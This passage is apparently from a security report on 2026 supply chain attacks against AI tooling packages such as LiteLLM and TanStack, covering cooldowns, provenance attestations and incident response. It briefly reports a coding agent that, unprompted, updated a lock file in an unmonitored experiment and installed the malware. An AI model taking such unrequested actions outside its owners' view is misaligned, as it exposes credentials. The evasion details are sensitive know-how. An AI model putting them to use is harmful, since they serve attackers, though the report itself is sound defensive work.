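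Verdicts often spread slowly. PyPI served the October release for another hour and a half or more after security companies had spotted it, and the public databases were hours or days behind in March. Vendors can answer that their own customers receive verdicts directly. This is plausible and consistent with Sonatype's account of blocking the March versions within seconds, but most of the evidence comes from the vendors. A customer can test the claim by asking when the vendor's firewall first refused a download of LiteLLM 1.107.0 and whether it had let any through before then.

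The timing of installs supports the argument strongly for users as a whole, but less so for a single large organisation. Six minutes is about 6 percent of the October window, so a block at that point would have stopped roughly 94 percent of the malicious downloads. But a company with 100 pipelines that each make one unpinned install a day would still have a 34 percent chance of at least one infection in those six minutes, and a single infection may be enough for the attacker.

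The last premise doesn't hold for container images, editor plugins and anything else downloaded by another route. A company can close many of these gaps by forcing all downloads through one checkpoint, but that is a decision about its network, and faster detection doesn't make it easier.

So the argument holds for installs that pass through a firewall with a fast source of verdicts, except in the first few minutes after a malicious release. It doesn't hold for an SCA tool that compares installed versions with published advisories, because the malware could already have run by the time the tool raises an alert.

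### Finding out afterwards where the release went

SCA is much better suited to finding out, after an attack, which projects, images and machines had the malicious version. A company with a good inventory can search it for `litellm` 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 in minutes. If the advisory arrives five hours late, the search starts later but still works, because the versions are still on record.

The inventory has to cover past builds as well as the current one. If a project was rebuilt on the evening of 24 March, after PyPI had lifted the block, a scan the next morning would find a clean LiteLLM and no sign that the lunchtime build had installed the stealer. Companies can avoid this by saving a software bill of materials, the full list of packages, for every build. They also need to record the hash of each container image they run. On 21 October, the tag `latest` pointed to a clean LiteLLM image in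 the morning, a malicious one at noon and something else by evening, so only the hash shows which image a server ran.

Teams need to investigate further after a match. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that any machine or build job that installed the March versions exposed all its credentials. It also recommends looking for leftover malware, outgoing connections and activity in Kubernetes clusters, as well as the package itself.

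These records can still be useful months after an attack. Help Net Security reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen through the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A company that found its domain among them and had kept its build inventories from March could look up which builds had installed the release and decide which credentials to replace first.

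## Waiting before installing new releases

A package firewall can block a release only after receiving a verdict on it. A company can rely less on quick verdicts by waiting before it installs new releases. A dependency cooldown is a package manager setting that excludes every release younger than a chosen age, such as three days. The machine then installs the newest remaining version that fits its requirements.

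pip does this by discarding every file that PyPI received after the cutoff, before it picks the highest version. Suppose a build server with a three-day cooldown ran `pip install litellm` at 11:30 on 24 March, while PyPI was serving the two malicious versions. pip would have skipped both and installed the newest version from before 11:30 on 21 March. The malicious versions would have reached the required age on the morning of 27 March, almost 70 hours after PyPI blocked them. Willison tried the option with a four-day delay, and InfoQ (2026) reports that pip gave him an older version of his own package, LLM, instead of the latest one.

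A machine escapes harm if enforcement comes before its install. Scanners and firewalls try to bring enforcement forward, while a cooldown pushes the install back. No machine that applies the cooldown can install the release before the delay is over, so all of them are safe if:

time to enforcement < length of the cooldown

A company that waits before installing new releases doesn't need a fast feed of verdicts, because the registry's own removal of a malicious release is enough. With a three-day cooldown, the company with 100 unpinned pipelines would have no risk of infection in an eight-minute window, down from 43 percent. If the registry takes five days to remove a release, the same company is exposed for the last two days, even with the cooldown.

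Pinning keeps a project on one version, while a cooldown limits which versions it can move to, so a team with a lock file still benefits from a cooldown whenever it refreshes the file. pip and uv also accept a fixed date as the cutoff, which makes a build give the same result months later. Because that date doesn't move forward, it acts more like a pin.

In a registry hold, the registry itself withholds a new release from everyone for a set time, so users don't have to configure anything. PyPI and npm have no general hold of this kind.

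### Settings and defaults

Since 2019, the update bot Renovate has supported a delay, or cooldown, before adopting new releases. It was originally meant to protect projects from breaking if a package they had adopted was withdrawn by its author, which npm allows within 72 hours of release (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). Security became the main reason for cooldowns in 2025. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, lists five JavaScript package managers that added one within six months. Among Python tools, uv has accepted relative delays such as "3 days" since December 2025 and pip since April 2026.

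| Tool | Setting for a three-day delay | Default | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| uv | `exclude-newer = "3 days"` | Off | User overrides the delay |
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` | Off | User overrides the delay |
| npm | `min-release-age=3` | Off | User exempts the package |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 4320` | One day | `pnpm audit --fix` exempts the fixed version |
| Dependabot | `default-days: 3` | Three days | No delay |
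| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge: "3 days"` | Off, except in an optional preset | No delay |

npm counts in days and pnpm in minutes, a difference that mcollina (2026), in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, warns about. A developer who copies the number 7 from an npm project into pnpm gets a delay of seven minutes. Checking the value can also mislead, because according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* notice on blocked packages, npm may display "null" for a delay that is in force.

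Version 11 of pnpm introduced a one-day default delay, which Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, describes as blocking releases less than a day old. But the release notes for *pnpm 11.1.3* explain that if nobody has changed the built-in value, pnpm adds a version that is too recent to the project's list of exceptions and continues with the install. Renovate's preset delays npm packages by three days, but jvt.me's *Building a more secure npm ecosystem with Mend Renovate* (2025) explains that this applies only to users who have opted in to its "best practices" configuration.

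Dependabot's default delay has the widest effect. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced on 14 July that the bot would wait three days before proposing any new version, in every kind of package it supports. Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot, about 9 percent, had set their own delay by the end of April 2026. Almost two-thirds of the general delays were seven days. Many projects had added the setting after a warning from a security checker such as zizmor, which by default flags anything under seven days, and this may partly explain why that length was so common. No project gave up the feature entirely. One project had no delay because it had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, and Dependabot ignored the line.

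### How many attacks a delay would have avoided

The developer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in a November 2025 blog post. Nesbitt reports that eight of the ten supply chain attacks Woodruff examined had attack windows of under a week, so a seven-day delay would have kept them from most users. In the post, quoted by Willison (2025), Woodruff conceded that cooldowns won't stop every attacker.

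GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies the company's default with a review of a larger set of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of them. It gives no exact count, and its examples, such as axios and the cryptocurrency library Solana web3.js, lasted only hours, so a one-day delay would also have avoided them. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that 12 hours would have been enough for axios and for s1ngularity, an earlier npm attack that lasted about four hours, but it still recommends a week.

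The same test is possible for the 2026 attacks with a known window or upper limit:

| Attack in 2026 | Time available | Shortest delay that avoids it (one, three or seven days) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | One day |
| telnyx, March | Up to 6 h 22 min | One day |
| axios, March | About 3 h | One day |
| PyTorch Lightning, April | Two days at most | Three days, possibly one |
| guardrails-ai, May | About 2 h at most | One day |
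| keyv 6.0.0 (ChainDrop), August | About 1 h 40 min | One day |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 1 h 44 min | One day |
| agent-framework, November | 31 min and 8 min | One day |

Waiting one day before installing a new release would have avoided at least seven of the eight listed attacks, and waiting three days would have avoided all of them. Waiting seven days would not have avoided any more, but the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed quickly. The extra four days are useful against attacks that take longer to discover.

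For several attacks, we can't test whether waiting would have helped because nobody has published when the malicious version was removed. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* notes that people could still download Tensorlake's malicious release when StepSecurity published its analysis. It gives no removal times for the October attack on SubQuery, a blockchain data framework, or for the September attack on MemTensor's memory plugin for AI agents.

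*Running list of supply chain attacks* (danlsol, 2026) describes an attack outside these registries, in which a new owner acquired more than 30 WordPress plugins and backdoored them. The code stayed dormant for months before it became active, so none of the three delays would have stopped it.

A delay in the update bots alone would have made a large difference in the axios attack. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that Dependabot switched a public repository to the malicious version five minutes after its release. At least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version. In the 527 that GitGuardian could still examine, bots had opened 154 pull requests. Projects merged 95 of these, including 50 that a bot merged with no human involved. One project's automation proposed the change 40 minutes after the release and merged it 16 minutes later. With today's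 default delay, Dependabot would have ignored that version until long after npm had removed it.

### Security fixes that arrive late

Woodruff called cooldowns free, easy and very effective. insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, replied a day later that only "easy" was true.

Waiting periods also delay security fixes. codenote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a team whose package manager refused a patch because it was less than 24 hours old. The team considered switching the delay off, but worried that somebody would forget to restore it and that other packages would jump to their newest versions while it was off, so it exempted only the packages that needed fixing. Such situations are becoming more common as AI tools find vulnerabilities faster, and attackers can also use a published fix to work out the flaw.

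Update bots handle this fairly well. Dependabot and Renovate propose security updates immediately, and Nesbitt reports that Dependabot also turns off the delay in pnpm and Yarn for those updates, so a project's setting doesn't block the fix. But the exemption requires a published advisory, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the fix waits like any other release.

Someone who uses pip directly has to override the delay by hand. PyPI recommends setting it to zero days for one command and naming the exact version needed. The setting applies to the whole command, so pip may also install brand-new releases of that package's dependencies. uv can exempt a single package, which is safer. Hex, Elixir's package manager, perhaps handles this best, because it automatically lifts the delay for a package whose locked version has an advisory against it.

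The effect of waiting a few days depends on how quickly a team normally updates. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which many developers didn't know about security advisories or were reluctant to act on them, and a three-day delay changes little for a team that takes a month to update. For a team that patches internet-facing servers within hours, the delay leaves known vulnerabilities open significantly longer, and a LiteLLM gateway may well be one of those servers.

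Waiting also delays new features. LiteLLM releases a minor version about every eight days, so users would be a version behind for three days out of eight with a three-day delay, and for seven out of eight with a seven-day delay. People who want support for a model on the day it comes out will be tempted to turn the delay off.

### Fewer early users to notice trouble

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait depend on other people getting hacked first. If waiting works only because someone who didn't wait installs the malware and raises the alarm, it can't work for everybody.

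The argument that detection depends on early installers has some support from March, when a frozen laptop at FutureSearch led to what was apparently the first report PyPI received of the attack. But scanners examine releases whether or not anyone has installed them. Even if every user had waited three days, scanners would have flagged the axios dependency and October's LiteLLM release just as early.

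Early users are also unlikely to disappear. Datadog Security Labs reports that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Even if nine in ten of the machines that take LiteLLM's newest version adopted a cooldown, between 57 and 85 a minute would still install a new release at once. Losing early users would matter more for a small package such as `agent-framework`, which would go from one or two immediate installs a minute to one every five to eight minutes. An attack that no scanner recognised could then take longer to be discovered.

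The moral part of Paterson's objection is harder to answer, since people who install without a delay tend to know the least about the risk. This is a good argument for turning delays on by default, as Dependabot does, and for having the registry delay new releases.

### Malware that outlasts the delay

An attacker who knows that most users wait three days before installing a release can write malware that does nothing for the first four days. GitHub acknowledges that its default cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by a maintainer, and Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to adapt as cooldowns spread. Code that stays inactive when tested alone, such as DevGating, is well suited to evading a cooldown.

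Waiting out a cooldown is riskier for the attacker, though. The malicious code sits in public for days, where static scanners can read it, and a maintainer may notice a release that nobody on the project made. Any stolen token may stop working in the meantime. A worm such as ChainDrop would spread far more slowly if each new step took several days. A cooldown therefore probably stops the quick thefts that made up most of the 2026 attacks on AI tooling, but not the slower attacks, which are harder to carry out, so being four days old doesn't show that a release is safe.

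### Machines and tools that miss the delay

A cooldown protects only the installs that apply it. Paterson points out that a single `pip install litellm` outside a project's configuration would have bypassed a cooldown set for that project. PyPI therefore recommends configuring the cooldown for the whole machine.

Coding agents make this more important. GitGuardian warns that an agent may call pip on a machine whose owner has configured only uv, or download from the public registry when the company uses a mirror. During the March attack, GitGuardian investigated a case in which an agent decided to update a lock file in a machine-learning experiment that the company wasn't monitoring, and the update installed the malicious LiteLLM. GitGuardian advises setting a delay in every package manager on the machine, including those nobody uses. An agent could still override the delay, but is less likely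 to do so by accident. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* documents a single setting that applies the same delay whether pipx, a tool for installing Python applications, uses pip or uv.

Nesbitt notes that the code editor VS Code now waits two hours before automatically updating an extension, which is shorter than LiteLLM's exposure window in March. The wait doesn't apply to manual updates, new installs, or updates from publishers VS Code trusts, including Microsoft and OpenAI.

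A delay that covers only direct dependencies can miss malicious transitive ones. The malicious SubQuery package `@subql/common` 5.8.3 fitted the version ranges of existing SubQuery tools, so a user could receive it by installing an older, genuine tool. pnpm's delay covers both direct and transitive dependencies. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* explains that the bot leaves transitive dependencies to the package manager. For npm, Renovate passes on the cutoff date, but if the existing lock file contains a release newer than that date, npm reports an error and Renovate retries without it.

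Grouped updates cause a similar problem in Dependabot. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* reports that when a project groups all its updates, one package that is old enough can cause Dependabot to include others that are too new. pnpm may then reject the update under its own one-day minimum release age, which is inconvenient but provides a second check.

Waiting works least well for components of GitHub workflows, because their age is hard to establish. Renovate's documentation warns that if somebody moves an existing version tag to new code, the bot may use the original release date and let the update through without waiting. The March attackers moved tags this way on `trivy-action`. GitGuardian found a few cases in which Renovate replaced a pinned commit with another under the same version number, and it recommends turning off such updates.

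### Time limits at the registry

Registries have begun to add time rules of their own. In July 2026 PyPI started refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old. A release on PyPI is a set of files, often one for each operating system and Python version, and before the change a project could add files years later. Someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that many teams had pinned for months. pip prefers the file that most closely matches the machine, so a team that pinned the version without recording hashes might have installed the new file.

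PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) states that, as far as its staff know, nobody had yet carried out an attack by adding malicious files to an old release. Staff had discussed a limit since January 2024, but some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. The LiteLLM and telnyx attacks revived the discussion, and a check of the 15,000 most popular packages found only 56 that had added files for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The discussion thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* reports a broader query, which found that since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added files 14 days or more after a release and 2,478 had done so after a day or more. A one-day limit would therefore have disrupted about twice as many projects. One participant argued that PyPI could always relax the rule later but couldn't undo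 an attack that happened without it.

The limit is longer than most cooldowns, so an attacker can still add a file to a ten-day-old release. pip would skip that file because it measures the delay from when PyPI received each file. A tool that looks only at the release's age could treat the file as old enough. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the limit yet, because there is no official way to check whether a release is closed to new files.

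In July, alongside Dependabot's delay, GitHub also blocked install scripts in npm 12. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it also began phasing out access tokens that can bypass two-factor authentication, the kind that ChainDrop's worm looked for. These changes don't delay releases, but they make the first hours after a release less dangerous.

### Scanning every release before publication

Paterson would go further and have registries hold every release in an upload queue. Scanners would examine it there, anyone could read the changes, and volunteers could test it. The registry would also notify the project's maintainers of the pending release, so they could stop it if they hadn't made it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already does something similar. Its new packages wait two to ten days before moving from the "unstable" collection to "testing". The community-run Ruby server gem.coop offers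 users an optional 48-hour hold, which is still in beta.

A queue would fix most of the problems with individual settings. It would cover one-off installs on laptops, careless agents and developers who have never heard of cooldowns, and nobody would unknowingly test new releases for everyone else. It would also make a stolen publishing token much less useful.

The scale is a serious obstacle, but false alarms may be a bigger one. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook counts 3.9 million new files on PyPI in 2025, or more than seven a minute. PyGuard's cost of 2.3 cents a package suggests that automated scanning at that rate is affordable. But each false alarm would hold up a legitimate release until an administrator reviewed it. Going by Montaruli and colleagues' detector, PyPI would have to choose between about 21 false alarms a day and a setting that produces about two but misses more than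 half of the malicious releases.

Security fixes would need a faster route through the queue, and attackers would try to use it. Paterson suggests charging companies for quicker human review, with the automated checks still running to completion. Attackers can also run an open-source scanner such as GuardDog themselves and adjust their malware until it passes. Holding releases back from everyone also removes the warnings that come from early victims, so malware that the scanners miss would get its first real installs when the queue releases it to all users at once.

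Holding new releases for about an hour, just long enough for automated scanners to finish, seems better than holding them for several days. It would delay urgent fixes only slightly, and it would have been long enough for the scanners that caught axios's dependency and October's LiteLLM release. The registry would still need to receive their findings before the hold ended. In March, an hour's hold on LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have ended at 11:52, six minutes before PyPI's first report, which depended on a laptop that had already installed the release. Package Analysis had produced its result by then, but PyPI would have needed to receive it directly.

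## What a build record can and cannot show

Holding a new release for an hour would give scanners time to analyze its code. Checking where a release came from takes only seconds and doesn't require reading the code, but this works only if the project builds its releases in a workflow that produces a signed record.

### Who signs what

Trusted publishing replaces a stored publishing token with proof of which workflow is uploading. For a Python project that builds on GitHub, it works like this:

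1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which workflow file may publish the project.
2. When that workflow runs, it requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a short signed statement that gives the repository, the workflow and the branch.
3. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the maintainer's entry.
4. If they match, PyPI returns a publishing token that works only for that project and expires within minutes. The workflow uses it to upload the files.

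npm's version works in much the same way. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes the kind of theft this prevents. Attackers changed the workflows of many repositories so that they sent stored PyPI tokens to outside servers. The attackers got some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which invalidated them all.

A provenance attestation relies on the same identity token. The workflow presents it to Sigstore, a public signing service, which issues a certificate identifying the workflow. The workflow then signs a statement that gives the package file's hash and identifies the repository, workflow, branch and run that built it. Sigstore keeps a public log of signatures, and the registry publishes the attestation next to the file.

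In a build record, GitHub confirms the workflow's identity, Sigstore links that identity to the signature, and the workflow attests that it built the file. The record does not show what the code in the file does.

To check a release, a tool computes the file's hash, verifies the signature and compares the repository and workflow with the ones it expects. The comparison is essential because anyone can set up a repository and get a valid attestation for malware. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build records, notes that provenance protects well against impostor packages because an impostor can't produce a record from the genuine repository.

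### Uploads that skipped the build

The check works best when an attacker uploads a release directly, bypassing the project's workflow. In November, the malicious version 1.26.1 of Microsoft's `agent-framework` looked wrong as soon as it appeared. Read found no tag for it in Microsoft's repository, where the project tags the source code of each release. It came only as a wheel, whereas genuine releases come with a source archive too. Genuine releases also appear together with an `agent-framework-core` of the same number, but no core 1.26.1 existed. Read concluded that someone may have built the release elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI.

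These signs come from the project's habits, so anyone could have checked them without a signed record, but they are weaker evidence. An attacker can easily add a source archive. Creating a tag is harder because it requires access to the repository, but some maintainers add the tag after the upload, so a check that ran too early would raise a false alarm.

Two official packages showed similar gaps in May. StepSecurity found no tags, releases or build runs for the three malicious versions of Microsoft's `durabletask`. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports the same gaps for Mistral's library and adds that the upload bypassed a pipeline that used trusted publishing. A project that uses trusted publishing can therefore still be open to direct uploads, because its maintainers' other tokens and logins may keep working. Removing those is as important as setting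 up trusted publishing.

### Eighty-four malicious versions with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm, two for each package, at about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. TanStack's JavaScript libraries aren't AI tooling, but the attack spread to packages that are. The malicious TanStack versions had valid attestations that listed TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch.

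traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that Tanner Linsley, TanStack's creator, published the same day. The attacker didn't steal an npm token or change the release workflow. TanStack had another workflow that measured how much each proposed change would add to the size of its packages. This workflow ran automatically on pull requests from strangers, and it ran the strangers' code with access to the main repository's build cache. (A build cache stores downloaded components so that later builds can reuse them.) On the morning of 11 May the attacker opened a pull request whose code put tampered files into that cache. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

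Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the tampered files from the cache, as designed. The attacker's code then ran inside the release job, took the job's identity token from the computer's memory, and used it to publish directly to npm.

npm had no reason to refuse. GitHub had issued the token to TanStack's release workflow, and the details matched what TanStack had registered. The attestations were also accurate, since the files did come from that workflow. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them, but this attacker needed one only for seconds.

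The harmful code also sat at an address that looked official. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's advisory, GitHub serves code from any fork (a copy of a repository that anyone can make) under the original's address, so the attacker needed only a fork, not the write access to TanStack's repository that SafeDep inferred.

### Who noticed, and how soon

Outsiders discovered the attack, and TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. Linsley's summary credits Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity with detecting it within 20 minutes. In Linsley's timeline, however, a researcher with the username carlini opened a public issue fully describing the malicious code at about 19:50, about half an hour after the first uploads and 24 minutes after the second set. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, writes that StepSecurity's automated analysis detected the attack.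 StepSecurity and carlini may well have found it independently. Socket also phoned Linsley as the team was starting its response.

Removal took longer because TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the versions itself. npm doesn't let a project unpublish a version that other packages depend on. Linsley emailed npm's security team at about 20:30 and later estimated that relying on npm added hours during which people could still install the malware.

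The build system held one clue, which was that both workflow runs failed and yet new packages appeared on npm. The attacker's code had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. SLSA argues that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught this within minutes and could have shortened the exposure window by hours. Detection within minutes is plausible, although a check at the moment of upload would have been too early. By Linsley's timeline, the first run was marked as failed eight seconds after its packages reached npm, and the second after six seconds. Outsiders had already raised the alarm within half an hour, so an earlier alert would have shortened the exposure by hours only if npm had also acted sooner.

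Linsley considers it lucky that the tests broke. If they had passed, the runs would have looked normal, and he thinks the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### From TanStack to Mistral and Guardrails AI

The malware in the TanStack packages was a worm that spread with stolen credentials, as ChainDrop did later in the year. If it ran in a build job with the right permissions, it could also use the job's identity token to publish packages and generate attestations. Kurmi calls it the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations.

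The worm reached Mistral through a developer's computer. Mistral (2026) found that an affected device was involved but the company's infrastructure was not. The worm published nine malicious versions of Mistral's three npm packages, and these versions were available from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7*. The versions did no harm because their install script looked for a file called `tanstack_runner.js`, which the worm had packed under another name.

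The Python release, `mistralai` 2.4.6, did work. Someone uploaded it to PyPI shortly after midnight, and it stayed available for two to four hours. It isn't clear which credential the attacker used. SafeDep found that the npm malware searched for npm and GitHub tokens but not PyPI logins, so the attacker may have taken the PyPI credential some other way.

`guardrails-ai` 0.10.1 followed at about 01:00 UTC on 12 May, according to *CVE-2026-45758* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Gurucul, a security company, summarises the maintainers' explanation that an attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several of the organisation's repositories. This exposed stored publishing secrets, which the attacker used to upload the release. Trusted publishing prevents this kind of theft of publishing secrets. Gurucul's summary includes no link between the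 employee's token and TanStack, but the malicious release downloaded its second stage from git-tanstack.com, the attackers' own domain.

Neither Python release came from its project's release workflow, so checking for a matching build run could have flagged both immediately, but the TanStack packages that started the wave would have passed the same check.

### Whether a stricter build system would have helped

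Kurmi described the TanStack attestations as meeting Build Level 3 of the SLSA standard, and news reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated this. The SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other, so that no build can access the key that signs the record or plant files in a cache that another build will use.

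The SLSA project is defending its own standard here, but its argument holds for this attack, which depended on a shared cache. Isolation wouldn't stop every attack on a pipeline. If the release build installs a malicious dependency in the ordinary way, the malware runs inside the isolated build and the service still signs the result. The same is true of harmful code that someone has merged into the project's source.

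Independent rebuilding would have exposed the TanStack releases more directly. In an independent rebuild, someone else builds the package from the same source on their own machines and compares the results. TanStack's source code was clean, so a rebuild would have lacked the 2.3-megabyte malicious file in every package. The comparison works only if building the same source twice gives the same files, and it takes at least as long as a build. It also wouldn't reveal malicious code in the source.

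After the attack, TanStack removed the risky kind of workflow and made other changes, which it announced the next day. Linsley had pointed to a further gap in trusted publishing, where nobody reviews individual releases. Once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the release job can publish.

### An alarm for direct uploads only

Attackers have since published more malware with valid attestations. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten such versions of a code-generation tool in August. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case in September. LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release in October.

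Trusted publishing can also be flawed. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a weakness in how npm handles slugs, the short names used in web addresses. The weakness exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads.

| Malicious release in 2026 | How the attacker published | What a check of its origin would have found |
|---|---|---|
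| TanStack, 84 versions, May | Through the release workflow | Correct repository, workflow and branch, but a failed run |
| mistralai 2.4.6, May | Direct upload | No tag, commit or release run |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1, May | Direct upload with stolen secrets | No release run |
| durabletask, 3 versions, May | Direct upload with stolen credentials | No tags, releases or build runs |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, 10 versions, August | With valid provenance | Nothing wrong with the provenance |
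| agent-framework 1.26.1, November | Probably direct upload | No tag, source archive or matching core package |

A check of this kind could have detected the direct uploads in a few seconds, while most human reports took half an hour or more. It also avoids much of the base-rate problem that scanners have, because it compares a project with its own history and raises an alarm only when the project changes how it publishes. Maintainers sometimes change build services or upload an urgent fix by hand, but far less often than they release new versions.

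If an attacker controls the build pipeline, the attestation check won't detect the attack, however long anyone waits. The check could do harm if a security team took a valid attestation as a reason to skip other checks. The TanStack releases were easy to spot by their contents. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with a compromised one and found that the unpacked size had grown from about 0.9 to 3.2 megabytes, while the publisher was the same.

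Attackers who know that a project checks for direct uploads have a reason to attack its pipeline instead. That is harder, because they need either a workflow mistake to exploit or control of an account with enough rights. The November attack on Microsoft suggests that direct uploads still work.

### How many packages have attestations

About 17 percent of uploads to PyPI in 2025 came with an attestation, according to PyPI's review of the year. An installer that required attestations would therefore have rejected most new files. By default, pip and npm accept packages without them. npm users can verify attestations by running `npm audit signatures`, but it checks packages that are already installed.

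Many projects have never published an attestation, so its absence from their new releases means nothing. A drop from a project's earlier standard is more informative, and pnpm (2025) describes a setting, `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, that blocks a version if its publisher used weaker authentication than for earlier versions. The block takes effect on the user's machine before the install, so it doesn't have to wait for an advisory or for the registry to act. Users can exempt a version when a project has a good reason for the change, such as a move to a new build service. The setting wouldn't have blocked the TanStack releases, because they used the same trusted publisher as the clean versions before them.

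## Finding and isolating affected machines

Checks before installation do not protect a machine that already has the malicious release. A company often learns of the release from an alert or a news report, hours after its builds may have installed it. It then has to work out which machines are affected while the malware may still be running on them.

### The first hours, in order

This procedure assumes that one machine is under suspicion and nobody yet knows how many others there are.

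1. Disconnect the suspect machine from the network without running Python, pip or npm on it. Malware that is still running can steal more or fetch new code.
2. Block the malicious versions at the company's package proxy, and pause update bots and pipelines that install unpinned packages. Caches and mirrors can keep supplying a release after the registry has removed it.
3. Copy the evidence, meaning disk images, build logs, and proxy and DNS logs. Logs expire, and rebuilding a machine destroys whatever was on it.
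4. Revoke the credentials that the machine could reach, working from a clean computer. The attacker already has copies.
5. Search for other machines that received the release, and start again at step 1 for each one.
6. Rebuild the affected machines before reconnecting them.

Different people can work on steps 2 to 5 at the same time. In October, the attacker began testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after taking them, according to Help Net Security, so a team that waits to finish its search before revoking anything may be too late.

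### Exposed, installed or run

A build was exposed if it could have received the malicious release. It installed the release if the package's files reached its disk, and it ran the release if the malicious code started.

Exposure depends on install settings and timing. A build that installed LiteLLM on 21 October between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC without pinning an exact version was exposed. To rule out exposure, a team has to show that the package could not have been installed, either directly or as a transitive dependency. The LiteLLM team did this for the malicious Mistral release in May.

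The best evidence of installation is a build log with the exact version number or, on a machine that still exists, the folder `litellm-1.107.0.dist-info`, which the package manager creates next to the package's code. An audit of the project's repository would have missed the malware in the distributed files because, according to menow.fr, the official GitHub tag for 1.107.0 was clean.

Evidence that the code ran includes connections to the attacker's server, unfamiliar background processes, and files the malware created. The October stealer left a marker file after its first collection so it wouldn't repeat the work. ITmedia reports that GMO Flatt Security advises checking for such files as well as proxy and DNS records.

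Snyk notes that even a code editor's language server can trigger a startup hook, so it is safest to assume the code ran wherever it was installed. If the code runs only on import, a team with good records of what the machine did can sometimes show that no program loaded it.

### Why isolation comes first

In March, LiteLLM told users to check their installed version with `pip show litellm`. That command starts Python, so it would have run the hook in 1.82.8 again. HackerNoon (2026) published a checklist with the same command.

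By October the advice had changed. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company told users not to run pip first, and to delete the malicious files from the command line and stop the background process. The same article still lists `pip show litellm` among the ways to look for the release. A plain file search doesn't start Python:

`find / -name "litellm-1.107.0.dist-info"`

If a stealer runs again on an infected machine, it can take credentials added since the first run. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the October malware's background process reran the stealer every hour and also fetched new code. If a developer replaced a stolen key at 14:00 and saved the new one on the infected laptop while it was still connected, the attacker could have had it by 15:00.

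The way a team isolates a machine affects what evidence survives. HackerNoon recommends stopping all LiteLLM containers and scaling Kubernetes deployments to zero. This stops the malware running in those containers, but Kubernetes also deletes the containers and any files written inside them. Blocking the containers' network traffic first leaves time to copy those files.

### A worm that reacted to revocation

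The worm that spread from TanStack in May complicated the usual advice to revoke stolen credentials immediately. According to Snyk, the worm installed a background service named `gh-token-monitor` on Linux and macOS. Every 60 seconds the service used the stolen token to contact GitHub, and if GitHub returned an error, as it does for a revoked token, the service tried to delete the user's home directory.

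Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a company's response to the worm and states that revoking the token first would have erased a developer's home directory. Neither this report nor Tox (2026), *Mini Shai-Hulud*, gives an example of a machine that lost its files. *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that a bug stopped the delete command on modern Linux, but Wiz found a version with the bug fixed within 24 hours. The mechanism is therefore well supported, while actual damage is unconfirmed.

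Early advice conflicted on when to replace secrets. *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (heise online, 2026) relayed Socket's recommendation to replace all secrets immediately, starting with npm tokens. Tox advises leaving the GitHub token alone until someone has removed the service and searched the lock files, but the attacker can use it in the meantime.

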